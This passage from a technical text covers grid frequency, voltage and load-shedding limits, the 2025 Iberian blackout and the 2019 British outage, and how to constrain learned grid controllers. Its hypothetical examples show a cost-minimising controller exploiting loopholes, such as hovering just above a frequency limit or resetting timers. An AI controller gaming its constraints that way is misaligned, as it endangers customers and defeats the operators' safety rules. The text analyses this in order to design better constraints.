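Plants may not yet meet these requirements. Some older inverters would need new hardware, and FERC allows exemptions for them. Owners have also had trouble getting help from equipment makers. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026), from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, describes guidance on enforcement discretion for owners who cannot finish design work in time. The requirements may change again, since a successor, PRC-029-2, passed its industry ballot in July 2026 with 88%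 approval, according to NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 312* (2026).

Anyone writing a hard constraint therefore needs the actual frequency trip settings of the plants on the grid. A rule that assumes every solar farm will stay connected at 57.5 Hz is unsafe if some disconnect at 58.5 Hz.

### A grid that sits slightly low

Suppose a learned controller in Texas has one frequency rule, f ≥ 59.3 Hz. Raising output costs money, so after a fault it leaves the grid at 59.35 Hz, which satisfies the rule at every measurement. After nine minutes, however, the standard no longer prevents conventional generators from disconnecting. Several with similar relay settings may disconnect at almost the same time, when governors have already used much of their reserve. Frequency then falls below 59.3 Hz, and the controller has no good action left. In the West, the disconnections could begin after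 three minutes.

The rule's designer has to decide when its timer resets. If it resets whenever frequency rises above 59.4 Hz, the controller can spend eight minutes at 59.35 Hz, ten seconds at 59.45 Hz and then repeat the cycle all day. PRC-029-1 prevents this for inverters by adding up all the time outside the continuous range within any ten minutes. Even that count would permit 299 seconds outside the range in every ten minutes, which adds up to nearly half the day. A turbine also needs a count that never resets, because fatigue accumulates over its whole life.

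Frequency rarely stays at one level, so a cautious designer could add up the fraction of the allowance used at each level:

Σ Δt / T(f) < 1

Here Δt is the time spent at frequency f, and T(f) is the time generators must tolerate there. In the East, eight minutes at 59.3 Hz use 60% of the allowance and two minutes at 59.0 Hz use 49%. Neither period exceeds its own limit, but the total is 109%, so this rule would have required action earlier. Adding the fractions assumes that damage accumulates in proportion to time, which is only approximately true.

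### Limits on the rate of change

Many small generators on local networks have loss-of-mains protection, which disconnects them if their area becomes separated from the main grid. Rapidly changing frequency is one sign of separation, but a large fault elsewhere can also make frequency change rapidly, and generators then disconnect just when the grid needs them.

NESO, which operates the British grid, plans to keep the rate of change of frequency within 0.5 Hz per second. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* converts this limit into a minimum level of inertia. For a loss of 1.8 GW, the swing equation requires stored energy of 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 0.5), or 90 gigawatt-seconds. The lost unit also removes about 12 gigawatt-seconds, so the grid needs 102 gigawatt-seconds before the fault. An automatic check can test a schedule against this minimum hours ahead.

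NESO proposed lowering its minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigawatt-seconds, which it estimated would save £96 million a year. It also proposed buying more fast reserve. With both changes, it expected frequency to fall to 49.2 Hz once in 23 years and to 48.8 Hz once in 30 years.

A 1.8 GW loss would change frequency by 0.42 Hz per second at the old minimum and by exactly 0.5 Hz per second at the new one, which leaves no margin. If 0.1 GW of small generators disconnected at the same moment, the rate would rise to 0.53 Hz per second.

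The British regulator, Ofgem, commissioned an independent review of the proposal. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) broadly agreed that the grid could run with less inertia without unduly increasing risk. But he found that NESO had not shown clearly enough that its simulations reproduce a wide range of real events, or that its probabilities were right. Nine of the fifteen responses to Ofgem's own consultation opposed the change.

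Inverters on North American grids must ride through frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second, ten times the British figure. The 25% shortage described earlier would cause frequency to change at that rate if H were 2 s.

### The lowest point after a fault

A check on a schedule must also predict how low frequency would go after a fault. Suppose a fault removes ΔP gigawatts, and reserve then responds at a steady ρ gigawatts per second. Frequency falls until reserve has replaced the whole loss, after ΔP/ρ seconds. The rate of fall shrinks evenly to zero over that time, so the average rate is half the initial one:

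drop = f0 × ΔP² / (4HSρ)

Doubling the loss quadruples the drop in frequency. The formula assumes enough reserve to cover the loss and that the reserve starts without delay.

If reserve takes five seconds to replace a 1.5 GW loss in the 30 GW system with H = 4 s, frequency drops by 0.78 Hz to 49.22 Hz, just inside the European and British limit of 49.2 Hz. If it takes ten seconds, frequency drops by 1.56 Hz, far enough to trigger load shedding. EU rules gave British reserves ten seconds for full activation, but NESO now also uses batteries that respond much faster.

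### Local and average frequency

The Energy Community, which extends EU energy law to neighbouring countries, legally defines frequency as one consistent value over a timescale of seconds, with only minor differences between locations. These differences can matter in the first moments after a fault, because rotors near the lost generator slow first and the disturbance takes time to spread.

The swing equation describes the average frequency of the whole grid, weighted by each area's inertia. Suppose frequency falls at 0.8 Hz per second in a region with 20% of the inertia and at 0.3 Hz per second elsewhere. The average rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.40 Hz per second. A check of this average against a limit of 0.5 Hz per second would pass, even though relays in the region would measure 0.8.

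A local frequency reading can also be misleading. When a line switches out, the timing of the nearby voltage wave may jump slightly. A jump of 10 degrees, or 1/36 of a cycle, appears as a frequency shift of 0.28 Hz over a 0.1-second measuring window. The apparent rate of change is then 2.8 Hz per second, even if no rotor has changed speed. A 0.5-second window reduces the apparent rate to 0.11 Hz per second but delays the response to a real fall in frequency. PRC-029-1 specifies a window of at least 0.1 seconds and excludes the fault itself from the calculation. Bell warns that local jumps in voltage and its timing could set off loss-of-mains protection in Great Britain, and says NESO had not addressed this clearly enough.

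### The bounds as inequalities

The table uses British values. L is the largest loss to plan for, in gigawatts. E is the grid's stored energy and e is the part that disappears with the lost unit, both in gigawatt-seconds.

| Bound | Inequality | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal band | Minutes outside 49.8–50.2 Hz in a year ≤ 15,000 | Measurements |
| Momentary limit | 49.2 ≤ f ≤ 50.8 at every location | Measurements |
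| Recovery time | Seconds outside 49.5–50.5 Hz ≤ 60, and outside 49.8–50.2 Hz ≤ 900 | Measurements |
| Generator tolerance | Σ Δt / T(f) < 1 | Measurements and relay settings |
| Rate of change | 50L / (2(E − e)) ≤ 0.5 | Proposed schedule |
| Lowest point | f − 50L² / (4(E − e)ρ) ≥ 49.2 | Proposed schedule |

Under the last inequality, with L = 1.8 and E − e = 90, a grid at 50 Hz needs reserve that can replace the whole loss within 3.2 seconds. If the grid is at 49.8 Hz when the fault occurs, which is still within the normal band, the limit falls to 2.4 seconds. The check should therefore use the lowest frequency at which the controller may normally run the grid.

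## Voltage and line limits, and the Iberian blackout of 2025

A grid can run at exactly 50 Hz while one of its lines overheats, or while the voltage at one substation climbs until the generators there disconnect. Unlike frequency, voltages and line currents differ widely from place to place, and each has its own limits. A controller that keeps frequency within its bounds can therefore still cause a blackout. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, rising voltage caused generators to disconnect before frequency collapsed.

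### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Engineers often express it per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, so 440 kV on a 400 kV network is 1.10 per unit. When voltage is too low, lines must carry more current to deliver the same power, and motors may stall. Excessive voltage can damage insulation and transformers, so relays disconnect the equipment.

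On a high-voltage grid, voltage depends mainly on reactive power. Coils and capacitors store energy during part of each cycle and then return it. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is the size of this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. Producing it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

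A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The power engineer Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a line's production is nearly constant, while its absorption grows with the square of the current. Suppose a 400 kV line produces 60 Mvar and also absorbs 60 Mvar when it carries 560 MW. If an operator connects an identical line beside it, each carries 280 MW and absorbs only 15 Mvar. The pair now has a surplus of 90 Mvar, although the total power flow is unchanged. This surplus is why lightly loaded lines raise voltage.

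A common approximation gives the size of the effect:

ΔV / V ≈ ΔQ / S_sc

ΔQ is the change in reactive power, and S_sc is the short-circuit power, a measure of how strongly the grid resists voltage changes at that point. Where S_sc is 10,000 MVA, a surplus of 90 Mvar raises a 400 kV line's voltage by about 0.9%, or 3.6 kV.

Conventional generators can adjust their reactive power smoothly and automatically. Operators also switch shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power in fixed steps. Inverters can control voltage too, but in Spain the rules required wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power. These plants therefore absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell, even if the voltage was too high.

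### Line heating

The heat produced in a line is proportional to the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags towards the ground, so each line has a maximum current. A three-phase 400 kV line rated at 2,000 A can carry about 1,390 MW. If the voltage drops to 380 kV, the same power needs 2,105 A, which produces 11% more heat and overloads the line.

When a line disconnects, its flow moves to other lines almost at once. Two parallel lines of this kind, carrying 800 MW each, are well within their limits. If one disconnects, the other has to carry 1,600 MW, a third more than its rating, and overheats. A controller therefore has to check both the current each line carries now and the current it would carry if any other line disconnected. Bialek lists the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006 among the events in which lines disconnected one after another.

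### Volts per hertz

Transformers and generators have a limit on the ratio of voltage to frequency, because the magnetic flux in their iron cores is proportional to it. If the ratio gets too high, the core saturates and flux spreads into other metal parts, which overheat.

PRC-006-5, the North American load-shedding standard, limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at large generators and their transformers. With both quantities in per unit, NERC allows the ratio to exceed 1.18 for at most two seconds and 1.10 for at most 45 seconds in each simulated event. Both times are cumulative, so a brief return below the limit doesn't restart the count.

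A 60 Hz grid running at 58.0 Hz has a frequency of 0.967 per unit. If voltage is 1.10 per unit, the ratio of voltage to frequency is 1.10 / 0.967, or 1.14, which may last no more than 45 seconds in total. At the same frequency, a voltage just above 1.14 per unit raises the ratio above the two-second limit. Checking voltage and frequency separately can miss a breach of these limits, because a given voltage is more harmful at low frequency.

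PRC-006-5 also requires line owners to switch capacitors, reactors or lines automatically, where a load shedding programme calls for it, to control the overvoltage that shedding causes.

### Spain before the blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate the Iberian blackout. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. A Spanish government committee, Committee 28-A, had already published a detailed chronology in its *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

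Wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day, much of it in the south-west. Bialek considers the grid's inertia more than adequate. However, only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual, and most of them were in the centre and north. A plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator ran security assessments that morning and concluded that it did not need to replace the plant for the rest of the day.

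From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung across the peninsula about once every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes this oscillation to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which the grids of Iberia and eastern Europe swung in opposite directions. Such swings can split a grid if they grow, so the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol to damp them.

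Operators reconnected ten 400 kV lines, which tied the grid together more tightly but left each line more lightly loaded. Committee 28-A notes that operators had earlier disconnected some lines to avoid high voltage. Operators also cut exports to France, which reduced both the flow on Spain's lines and the output of solar plants in the south. Voltage had dipped below 390 kV during the oscillations, so they disconnected some shunt reactors.

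These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Between 12:26 and 12:28, the operator reconnected five reactors, and voltage fell again. It also ordered a conventional plant to start up to help control voltage, but the plant could not be ready until 14:00.

### A limit with almost no margin

Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, generators in Spain had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which generators could disconnect.

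Some plants had even lower settings. The first major disconnection, near Granada, occurred when the transmission network was at 417.9 kV. Committee 28-A found that a relay on the lower-voltage side of the plant's transformer was set to act at 242.5 kV, about 10% above nominal, apparently without delay. The rules required generators to withstand a brief overvoltage of that kind. An automatic check using the official 435 kV limit would have classified the network at Granada as safe, with 17 kV to spare, when the disconnections began.

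EPRI describes overvoltage as a persistent problem in Spain that frequently disconnected both generation and demand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the settings as one weakness among several. Some large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it. About 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the report. Operators had to switch reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

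### The cascade

Voltage was below 420 kV at 12:32:00 but then began to rise at many substations. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, partly because of scheduled changes in exports, and absorbed correspondingly less reactive power. Small wind and solar units cut their output by a further 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected.

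Three large losses followed in 21 seconds. The voltages in the table below come from different substations, so they do not form a single curve.

| Time | Event | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost near Granada | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost near Badajoz | 430 to 434 kV |
| 12:33:17–18 | 928 MW lost in five provinces | 437.9 kV at a site near Seville |
| 12:33:18.4 | Another plant disconnects | 443.8 kV |
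| 12:33:20.2 | Relays start to disconnect pumps | 49.5 Hz |
| 12:33:20.6 | Frequency reaches the first level for shedding customers | 49.0 Hz |
| 12:33:20.7 | A transformer disconnects | 456 kV and 48.9 Hz |
| 12:33:22.0 | Frequency reaches the last shedding level | 48.0 Hz |
| 12:33:23.1 | A line disconnects | 485 kV |
| 12:33:23.4 | Frequency passes the lowest level generators must withstand | 47.5 Hz |

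Each loss of generation raised voltage because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. Near Granada, Committee 28-A reports 418 kV just before the disconnection and 423.9 kV shortly afterwards. Voltage was already climbing, so the lost plant may not have caused all of this 5.9 kV rise, but the rise was larger than the margin between 435 and 440 kV.

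The early drops in frequency were too small to give much warning, because power from France made up most of the shortage. The loss at Badajoz lowered frequency by about 0.055 Hz, and the losses that followed lowered it by about 0.075 Hz. Imports reached 3,807 MW at 12:33:19.6. By then, generators in Iberia were too far out of step with those in the rest of Europe for the two regions to exchange power steadily. Within a second, the flow reversed and the peninsula was exporting 5,587 MW to France, which made the shortage in Iberia much worse.

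To counter the oscillations, operators had also set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 MW, and this now did further harm. In its usual mode, the link would have adjusted its flow to help the peninsula, which was short of power. Instead, it kept exporting after the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected. It stopped too at 12:33:24, and within another six seconds the Spanish mainland had no voltage.

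The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. More capacity to control reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Even if strictly enforced, the minimum-inertia rule described for Great Britain would therefore not have addressed the main problem. In a later paper, Bialek (2026) concludes that renewable generation was not in itself the cause, and blames system operation and control that had not adapted to the changing mix of generation.

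### What load shedding did to the voltage

Load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed. According to Committee 28-A, relays in Spain disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage stations in the first two stages. By the third of the six customer stages, they had also disconnected about 1,400 MW of consumers connected directly to the transmission grid, as well as customers on local networks. Frequency fell from 49.0 to 48.6 Hz in 0.4 seconds, then to 48.2 Hz in another 0.8 seconds. Shedding may have slowed the fall, although power was also surging back and forth across the French border at the time.

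Shedding also pushed voltage up. Bialek explains that the disconnected loads stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that had supplied them carried less current. ENTSO-E also includes this loss of absorption in its diagram of the causes. Committee 28-A concludes that shedding probably worsened the overvoltage but does not estimate by how much.

By a rough calculation, the effect could have been substantial. If the pumps had absorbed 20 Mvar for every 100 MW they consumed, disconnecting them would have removed about 410 Mvar of absorption. At the same ratio, the three large generation losses would have removed about 400 Mvar. The pumps' actual ratio may have been quite different, and the effect on voltage would also have depended on their location.

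Shedding did not start the cascade, however, because voltage had already reached 443.8 kV at one site nearly two seconds before the first pumps disconnected. After the last shedding stage, some voltages were more than 20% above nominal, high enough to keep disconnecting generators. Blocking the shedding would not have saved the grid, because frequency was falling quickly. Committee 28-A concludes that only enough reactive power absorption, added faster than the cascade was raising voltage, could have contained the cascade.

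*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, states that voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 per unit for only 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's incident classification scale counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so this one did not qualify. Thirty seconds is a suitable allowance for slow overheating, but it is far too long when relays can disconnect generators in a fraction of a second.

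### One safe set for all the limits

Even in simplified form, a grid's safe set needs at least four kinds of inequality:

f_min ≤ f ≤ f_max

V_min ≤ V_i ≤ V_max at every substation i

I_k ≤ I_max,k on every line k, now and after the loss of any other line

(V_i / V0) / (f / f0) ≤ 1.10 at every large generator i

V0 and f0 are the nominal voltage and frequency. The time allowances described earlier apply here too. V_max must also be below the voltage at which nearby generators actually disconnect, with enough margin to absorb the rise that one disconnection causes.

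The safe set has to cover these quantities jointly because most actions affect several of them. Suppose a generator has failed and the grid must shed at least 600 MW to stay above its frequency limit. Voltage in the area is 430 kV, the limit is 435 kV, and every 100 MW of shedding raises voltage by 1.5 kV. The voltage limit allows at most 333 MW of shedding, so no amount satisfies both limits.

If a shunt reactor switches in at the same time and lowers voltage by 6 kV, the voltage limit allows up to 733 MW of load shedding, so any amount between 600 and 733 MW is now acceptable. A program that handled only frequency would shed 600 MW and push voltage to 439 kV, while one that handled only voltage would shed nothing. Finding the safe combination requires checking both actions against both limits together.

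The operators' response to the Iberian oscillations had the same problem. Reconnecting lines and cutting exports made the grid more stable against oscillations and kept voltage within its official limit, but used up margin that the grid needed minutes later. A learned controller rewarded for damping oscillations and held to a hard limit of 435 kV could make the same choice. It would need a tighter voltage limit, or a rule that reserves enough reactive power for the next disconnection, to count as safe.

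Such a check depends on data that operators may not have. On the day of the blackout, neither the transmission operator nor local network companies could monitor most small solar installations. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel could not establish in its first investigation what caused most of the disconnections between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18. Wider margins can compensate for some of the missing data, but they make the grid more expensive to run.

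### What the panel recommends

The panel found that Europe's defence plans, the automatic schemes that act in an emergency, deal mainly with shortages of generation. It recommended that they also detect fast voltage changes and oscillations, and respond before the existing measures fail. It also recommended that load shedding account for local solar generation, so that relays do not disconnect areas that are supplying power to the grid. The panel said operators should be able to monitor power flows in real time down to individual local circuits, and hold regular emergency drills with generators and local network companies.

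Other recommendations would make an emergency less likely. Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, the range used elsewhere in Europe. Shunt reactors should switch automatically, and generators should respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power. Grid operators should also check generators' protection settings and make sure they can see how much reactive power remains available.

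These measures are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone adopts them. Spain's operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. In April 2026, the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against the operator and several power companies over alleged breaches of the rules.

North Macedonia suffered a blackout on 18 May 2025, less than three weeks after the Iberian one. Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E's investigation identified overvoltage as the cause there too.

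## Deterministic load shedding

When a grid has used up its reserve and frequency is still falling, the only remedy left is to disconnect customers, and nobody has time to choose which ones. Grid companies therefore decide in advance which circuits each load-shedding relay will disconnect and at what frequency.

### How a stage works

A relay measures frequency by timing the cycles of the local voltage. Once it has opened its circuit breaker, every customer on those circuits stays disconnected until network staff close the breaker again. All the relays with the same setting form a stage, and the scheme as a whole follows one rule:

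load shed = sum of P_k over every stage k with f_k ≥ lowest frequency reached

Here f_k is the frequency setting of stage k, and P_k is the load on its circuits.

Shedding load in stages roughly matches the amount disconnected to the size of the fault. A small shortage triggers only the first stage or two, while a large one pushes frequency low enough to trigger more. A single large block would be simpler, but after a moderate fault it would cut off far too many people and make frequency rise sharply.

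Engineers call such a scheme deterministic because the same frequency always triggers the same preset response. A trained neural network with fixed weights is also deterministic, since identical inputs give identical outputs, but it may have hundreds of inputs, and nobody can list its response to every combination of them. A relay has one input and a few settings, so an engineer can write down its response in every case.

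The rule fixes which breakers open, but the number of megawatts they remove depends on how much customers are using and local generators are producing at the time.

### The European parameters

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* sets the points at which load shedding starts and ends on each European grid, and limits the size of the stages in between. Percentages refer to total national load.

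| | Continental Europe | Great Britain | Nordic grid | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shedding starts | 49.0 Hz | 48.8 Hz | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
| Load to shed at the start | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| End point | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Total shed by the end point | 45% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Fewest stages | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Largest stage | 10% | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Permitted deviation | ±7% | ±10% | ±10% | ±7% |

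The target changes linearly between the two points. For continental Europe, the target at frequency f (in Hz) is 5% + 40% × (49 − f), which gives 25% at 48.5 Hz. A national scheme may deviate from this by 7% of total load, so anything from 18% to 32% complies at that frequency. Ireland has to shed 60% of its load within a range of 0.35 Hz.

Operators may add stages below the end point, and the British scheme in 2019 had them. According to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), written by a committee of government, regulator and industry, England and Wales had nine stages from 48.8 to 47.8 Hz, covering 60% of demand. The range extended down to 47.0 Hz until 2007, when the industry narrowed it out of concern that the lowest stages might act too late to save the grid.

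### What Article 15 adds

Article 15 of the regulation makes disconnecting customers the last resort. Unless frequency is falling too fast, generators must automatically raise their output before any customer loses power. Storage that is drawing power must also switch to generating, or disconnect, at a frequency above the level that triggers the first customer disconnections. Spain's hydroelectric pumps did this in 2025.

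Network companies must avoid adding any intentional delay to the operating time of relays and breakers. A delay would spare customers from disconnection during a brief frequency dip, but in a real emergency it lets frequency fall far enough to trigger load-shedding stages that would not otherwise have been reached.

They must also disconnect as few generators as possible, especially those that provide inertia. If a circuit with a small hydro station on it opens, the grid loses the station's inertia along with the load, and frequency then changes faster. Third, they must limit the risk that shedding pushes voltages or line flows out of bounds, as it probably did in Iberia. A local company that can't meet the rules on generators or voltage may propose an exception, which it and the transmission operator then assess by cost and benefit. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* allows no such exception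 for delays.

All the percentages are of netted demand, the load on a circuit minus the generation connected there. Opening the breaker on a circuit with 100 MW of load and 60 MW of solar output relieves the grid by only 40 MW. With 120 MW of solar output, it makes the shortage 20 MW worse. The regulation therefore doesn't count a stage that removes no netted demand.

Article 15 also permits shedding triggered by the rate of change of frequency. This trigger may act only before frequency reaches the first ordinary shedding stage, and only if frequency is falling faster than it would after the largest loss that grid operators plan for. An operator that uses it must send the regulator a detailed justification within 30 days.

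### A loss of 6 GW, step by step

Suppose the 30 GW system with H = 4 s is supplying 30 GW of load when it loses 6 GW of generation. Its relays have six stages, at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 Hz. The first sheds 5% of the load, or 1.5 GW, and each of the others sheds 8%, or 2.4 GW. Together they shed 45% by 48.0 Hz, as the EU requires. Each stage takes 0.15 seconds to act, the longest operating time that EU connection rules allow. Governors are too slow to matter here.

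Frequency falls at 50 × 6 / (2 × 4 × 30), or 1.25 Hz per second, and reaches 49.0 Hz after 0.8 seconds. It drops another 0.19 Hz before the first breakers open. Their opening reduces the shortage to 4.5 GW and slows the fall to 0.94 Hz per second. The same sequence repeats at the next setting.

| Stage | Setting | Breakers open after | Frequency by then | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
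| 1 | 49.0 Hz | 0.95 s | 48.81 Hz | 4.5 GW short |
| 2 | 48.8 Hz | 1.11 s | 48.66 Hz | 2.1 GW short |
| 3 | 48.6 Hz | 1.40 s | 48.53 Hz | 0.3 GW surplus |

Three stages of load shedding stop the frequency from falling at 48.53 Hz, 1.4 seconds after the fault. They shed 6.3 GW of load to offset 6 GW of lost generation, which is 5% too much, and frequency then climbs slowly. The calculation includes the lost generators' inertia. Removing it lowers the minimum only to 48.52 Hz.

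The outcome is much more sensitive to delay. If the network company added an intentional delay of 0.2 seconds to every relay, frequency would fall below 48.4 Hz before the third stage could act, and a fourth stage would also trip. The relays would then shed 8.7 GW for a loss of 6 GW.

Low inertia has a similar effect. With H = 2 s and no added delay, frequency would stop falling at 48.402 Hz, 0.002 Hz above the fourth stage's threshold. A dispatch program that lowers inertia can therefore change how many people lose power, even if the relay settings stay the same.

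### When an optimiser has already used the load

Many grids pay customers to reduce demand when power is expensive, and a learned controller could manage this well, for example by pausing car chargers, heat pumps or data centres for an hour. Suppose it has switched off 1.5 GW of demand this way just before the fault, and all of it happens to be on second-stage circuits. To save fuel, it has also reduced generation by 1.5 GW, so the grid is in balance at 50 Hz and every frequency limit holds.

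The second-stage breakers will still open on time, but they now disconnect only 0.9 GW of load. If stored energy is unchanged, the same 6 GW fault would unfold as follows.

| Stage | Setting | Breakers open after | Frequency by then | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 Hz | 0.95 s | 48.81 Hz | 4.5 GW short |
| 2 | 48.8 Hz | 1.11 s | 48.66 Hz | 3.6 GW short |
| 3 | 48.6 Hz | 1.34 s | 48.49 Hz | 1.2 GW short |
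| 4 | 48.4 Hz | 1.84 s | 48.36 Hz | 1.2 GW surplus |

Frequency falls further, so a fourth stage has to act. The relays shed 7.2 GW, 20% more than needed, on top of the 1.5 GW already off. Frequency then rises at 0.25 Hz per second and would pass 50 Hz in under seven seconds unless generators reduce their output.

The harm comes from taking the load from one stage. If the controller had taken 1.5 GW evenly from all the load on the grid, the first three stages would have shed 5.985 GW, within 15 MW of the loss. It could also have taken the load from customers on circuits outside the scheme, which carry 55% of the load.

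A hard constraint on the controller can prevent this. For every stage k, before each dispatch decision:

N_k ≥ p_k × D

N_k is the current net demand on the stage's circuits, p_k is the stage's planned share and D is total load. In the example, D has fallen to 28.5 GW, so the second stage needs 2.28 GW but has only 0.9 GW. The check fails, and the controller must reduce demand elsewhere. Rooftop solar panels producing 1.5 GW on second-stage circuits would weaken the stage just as much, and the same check would detect it.

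Some optimisers are designed to rely on the relays. Sarvarizadeh, Sigrist and colleagues (2025), in *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS*, describe a program that decides which power stations to start on a Spanish island. A statistical model estimates how much load shedding each possible generator failure would require. The program weighs this against operating costs and saves money by holding less reserve. The grid remains secure after the loss of any single generator, partly because the relays disconnect some customers.

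On a small island this may be a reasonable trade-off, since one generator can supply a large share of the load and full reserve is expensive. But it makes relays meant for faults beyond the plan part of the planned response, which leaves less load to shed if two units fail together.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London, and protection correctly cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. ESO, the company that then operated the British grid, describes what followed in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

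| Time | Event | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Small local generators (150 MW) disconnect and Hornsea wind farm cuts its output by 737 MW | 887 MW |
| 16:52:34 | A steam turbine at Little Barford power station stops (244 MW) | 1,131 MW |
| 16:52:34 | More small generators disconnect (about 350 MW) | 1,481 MW |
| 16:52:58 | Reserve stops the fall at 49.1 Hz | |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford stops (210 MW) | 1,691 MW |
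| 16:53:49 | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz and the first shedding stage acts | |
| 16:53:58 | Staff stop the second gas turbine (187 MW) | 1,878 MW |
| 16:57:15 | Frequency is back at 50 Hz | |

The regulator's account, Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), adds a net loss of about 200 MW as frequency reached 49 Hz, where some small generators had protection settings that few people had expected. It also includes an unexplained drift of 100 MW. By its estimate, the grid had lost at least 1,990 MW before any customers were disconnected.

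ESO held reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss it was planning for. The grid had 210 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, so that loss would have made frequency fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 210), or 0.119 Hz per second. This is just under the 0.125 Hz per second at which many older small generators disconnected. The actual loss of 1,131 MW gives 0.135 Hz per second, and another 350 MW disconnected at once. ESO had been managing the grid to stay below the threshold, and had earlier limited a group of power stations near Saltend to 969 MW partly for that reason.

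The first stage should have disconnected 5% of demand. Ofgem puts the actual amount at 892 MW, or about 4%. ESO had earlier reported 931 MW, which it calculated as 3.2% of the 29 GW on the transmission system. About 1.15 million customers lost power for up to 45 minutes.

Net demand on the transmission system fell by even less, only 350 MW, which is less than a quarter of the 1,450 MW that 5% of 29 GW would have been. ESO's simulations suggest that about 550 MW of local generation was lost at the same moment. E3C thinks the load shedding itself most likely disconnected this generation, but warns that the estimate comes from a simplified model.

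Ofgem and E3C offer several reasons why the stage disconnected less than planned:

- Frequency only just passed 48.8 Hz. Some relays did not react, and their permitted measuring error allowed for this. Ofgem considers this the main cause.
- The 5% refers to peak demand in a cold winter, and this was August.
- Generators on the same circuits offset part of the load.

A wrong setting also caused one company in southern Scotland to disconnect 22 MW too early, at 48.8 Hz, when shedding there should not begin until 48.5 Hz.

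The shedding still worked, returning frequency to above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds without a second stage. If 350 MW had been too little, frequency would have kept falling, the relays that had not yet acted would have done so, and a second stage would have shed another 5% at 48.75 Hz. A staged scheme can therefore tolerate considerable error in any one stage. However, the margin was small, and Ofgem warned that the shortfall could have made further stages necessary.

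The relays also disconnected some generators that ESO was paying to provide reserve, because those generators were on the circuits opened to shed demand. Two network companies then reconnected customers before ESO told them to, because of how they had configured their systems. The two companies agreed to pay a total of £1.5 million.

Ofgem recommended a fundamental review of the scheme. It wanted the rules to specify the outcome each stage must achieve and to account for local generation. The constraint N_k ≥ p_k × D would require data that did not exist at the time, because most local network companies recorded generation only every half hour.

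### Learned load shedding

Researchers have long regarded fixed stages as crude. The relays act without information about the fault's size or location, so they may shed too much load, too little, or load in the wrong place. A learned controller with measurements from the whole grid could in principle shed exactly enough load near the fault.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues tried this for voltage in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020). After a short circuit, voltage must recover to 0.8 per unit within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. On a standard test grid with 39 substations, their controller could shed up to 20% of the load at each of three substations at every step. They trained it on nine scenarios, with short circuits of different durations at three locations.

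The reward included a safety term with a weight λ. If any simulated run in a training round broke the voltage limits, the program doubled λ. Otherwise, it halved λ. Ten clean rounds in a row would divide the weight on safety by 1,024. The underlying constraint is also soft, because it limits only the average of the safety measure.

After a short circuit at a substation used in training, an ordinary learned controller left three substations below 0.9 per unit at the half-second limit, while the version with the safety term met every limit. The version with the safety term also did better after a short circuit at a substation absent from training. These results are encouraging, but two simulated faults are little evidence of how it would handle the thousands of faults a real grid may suffer.

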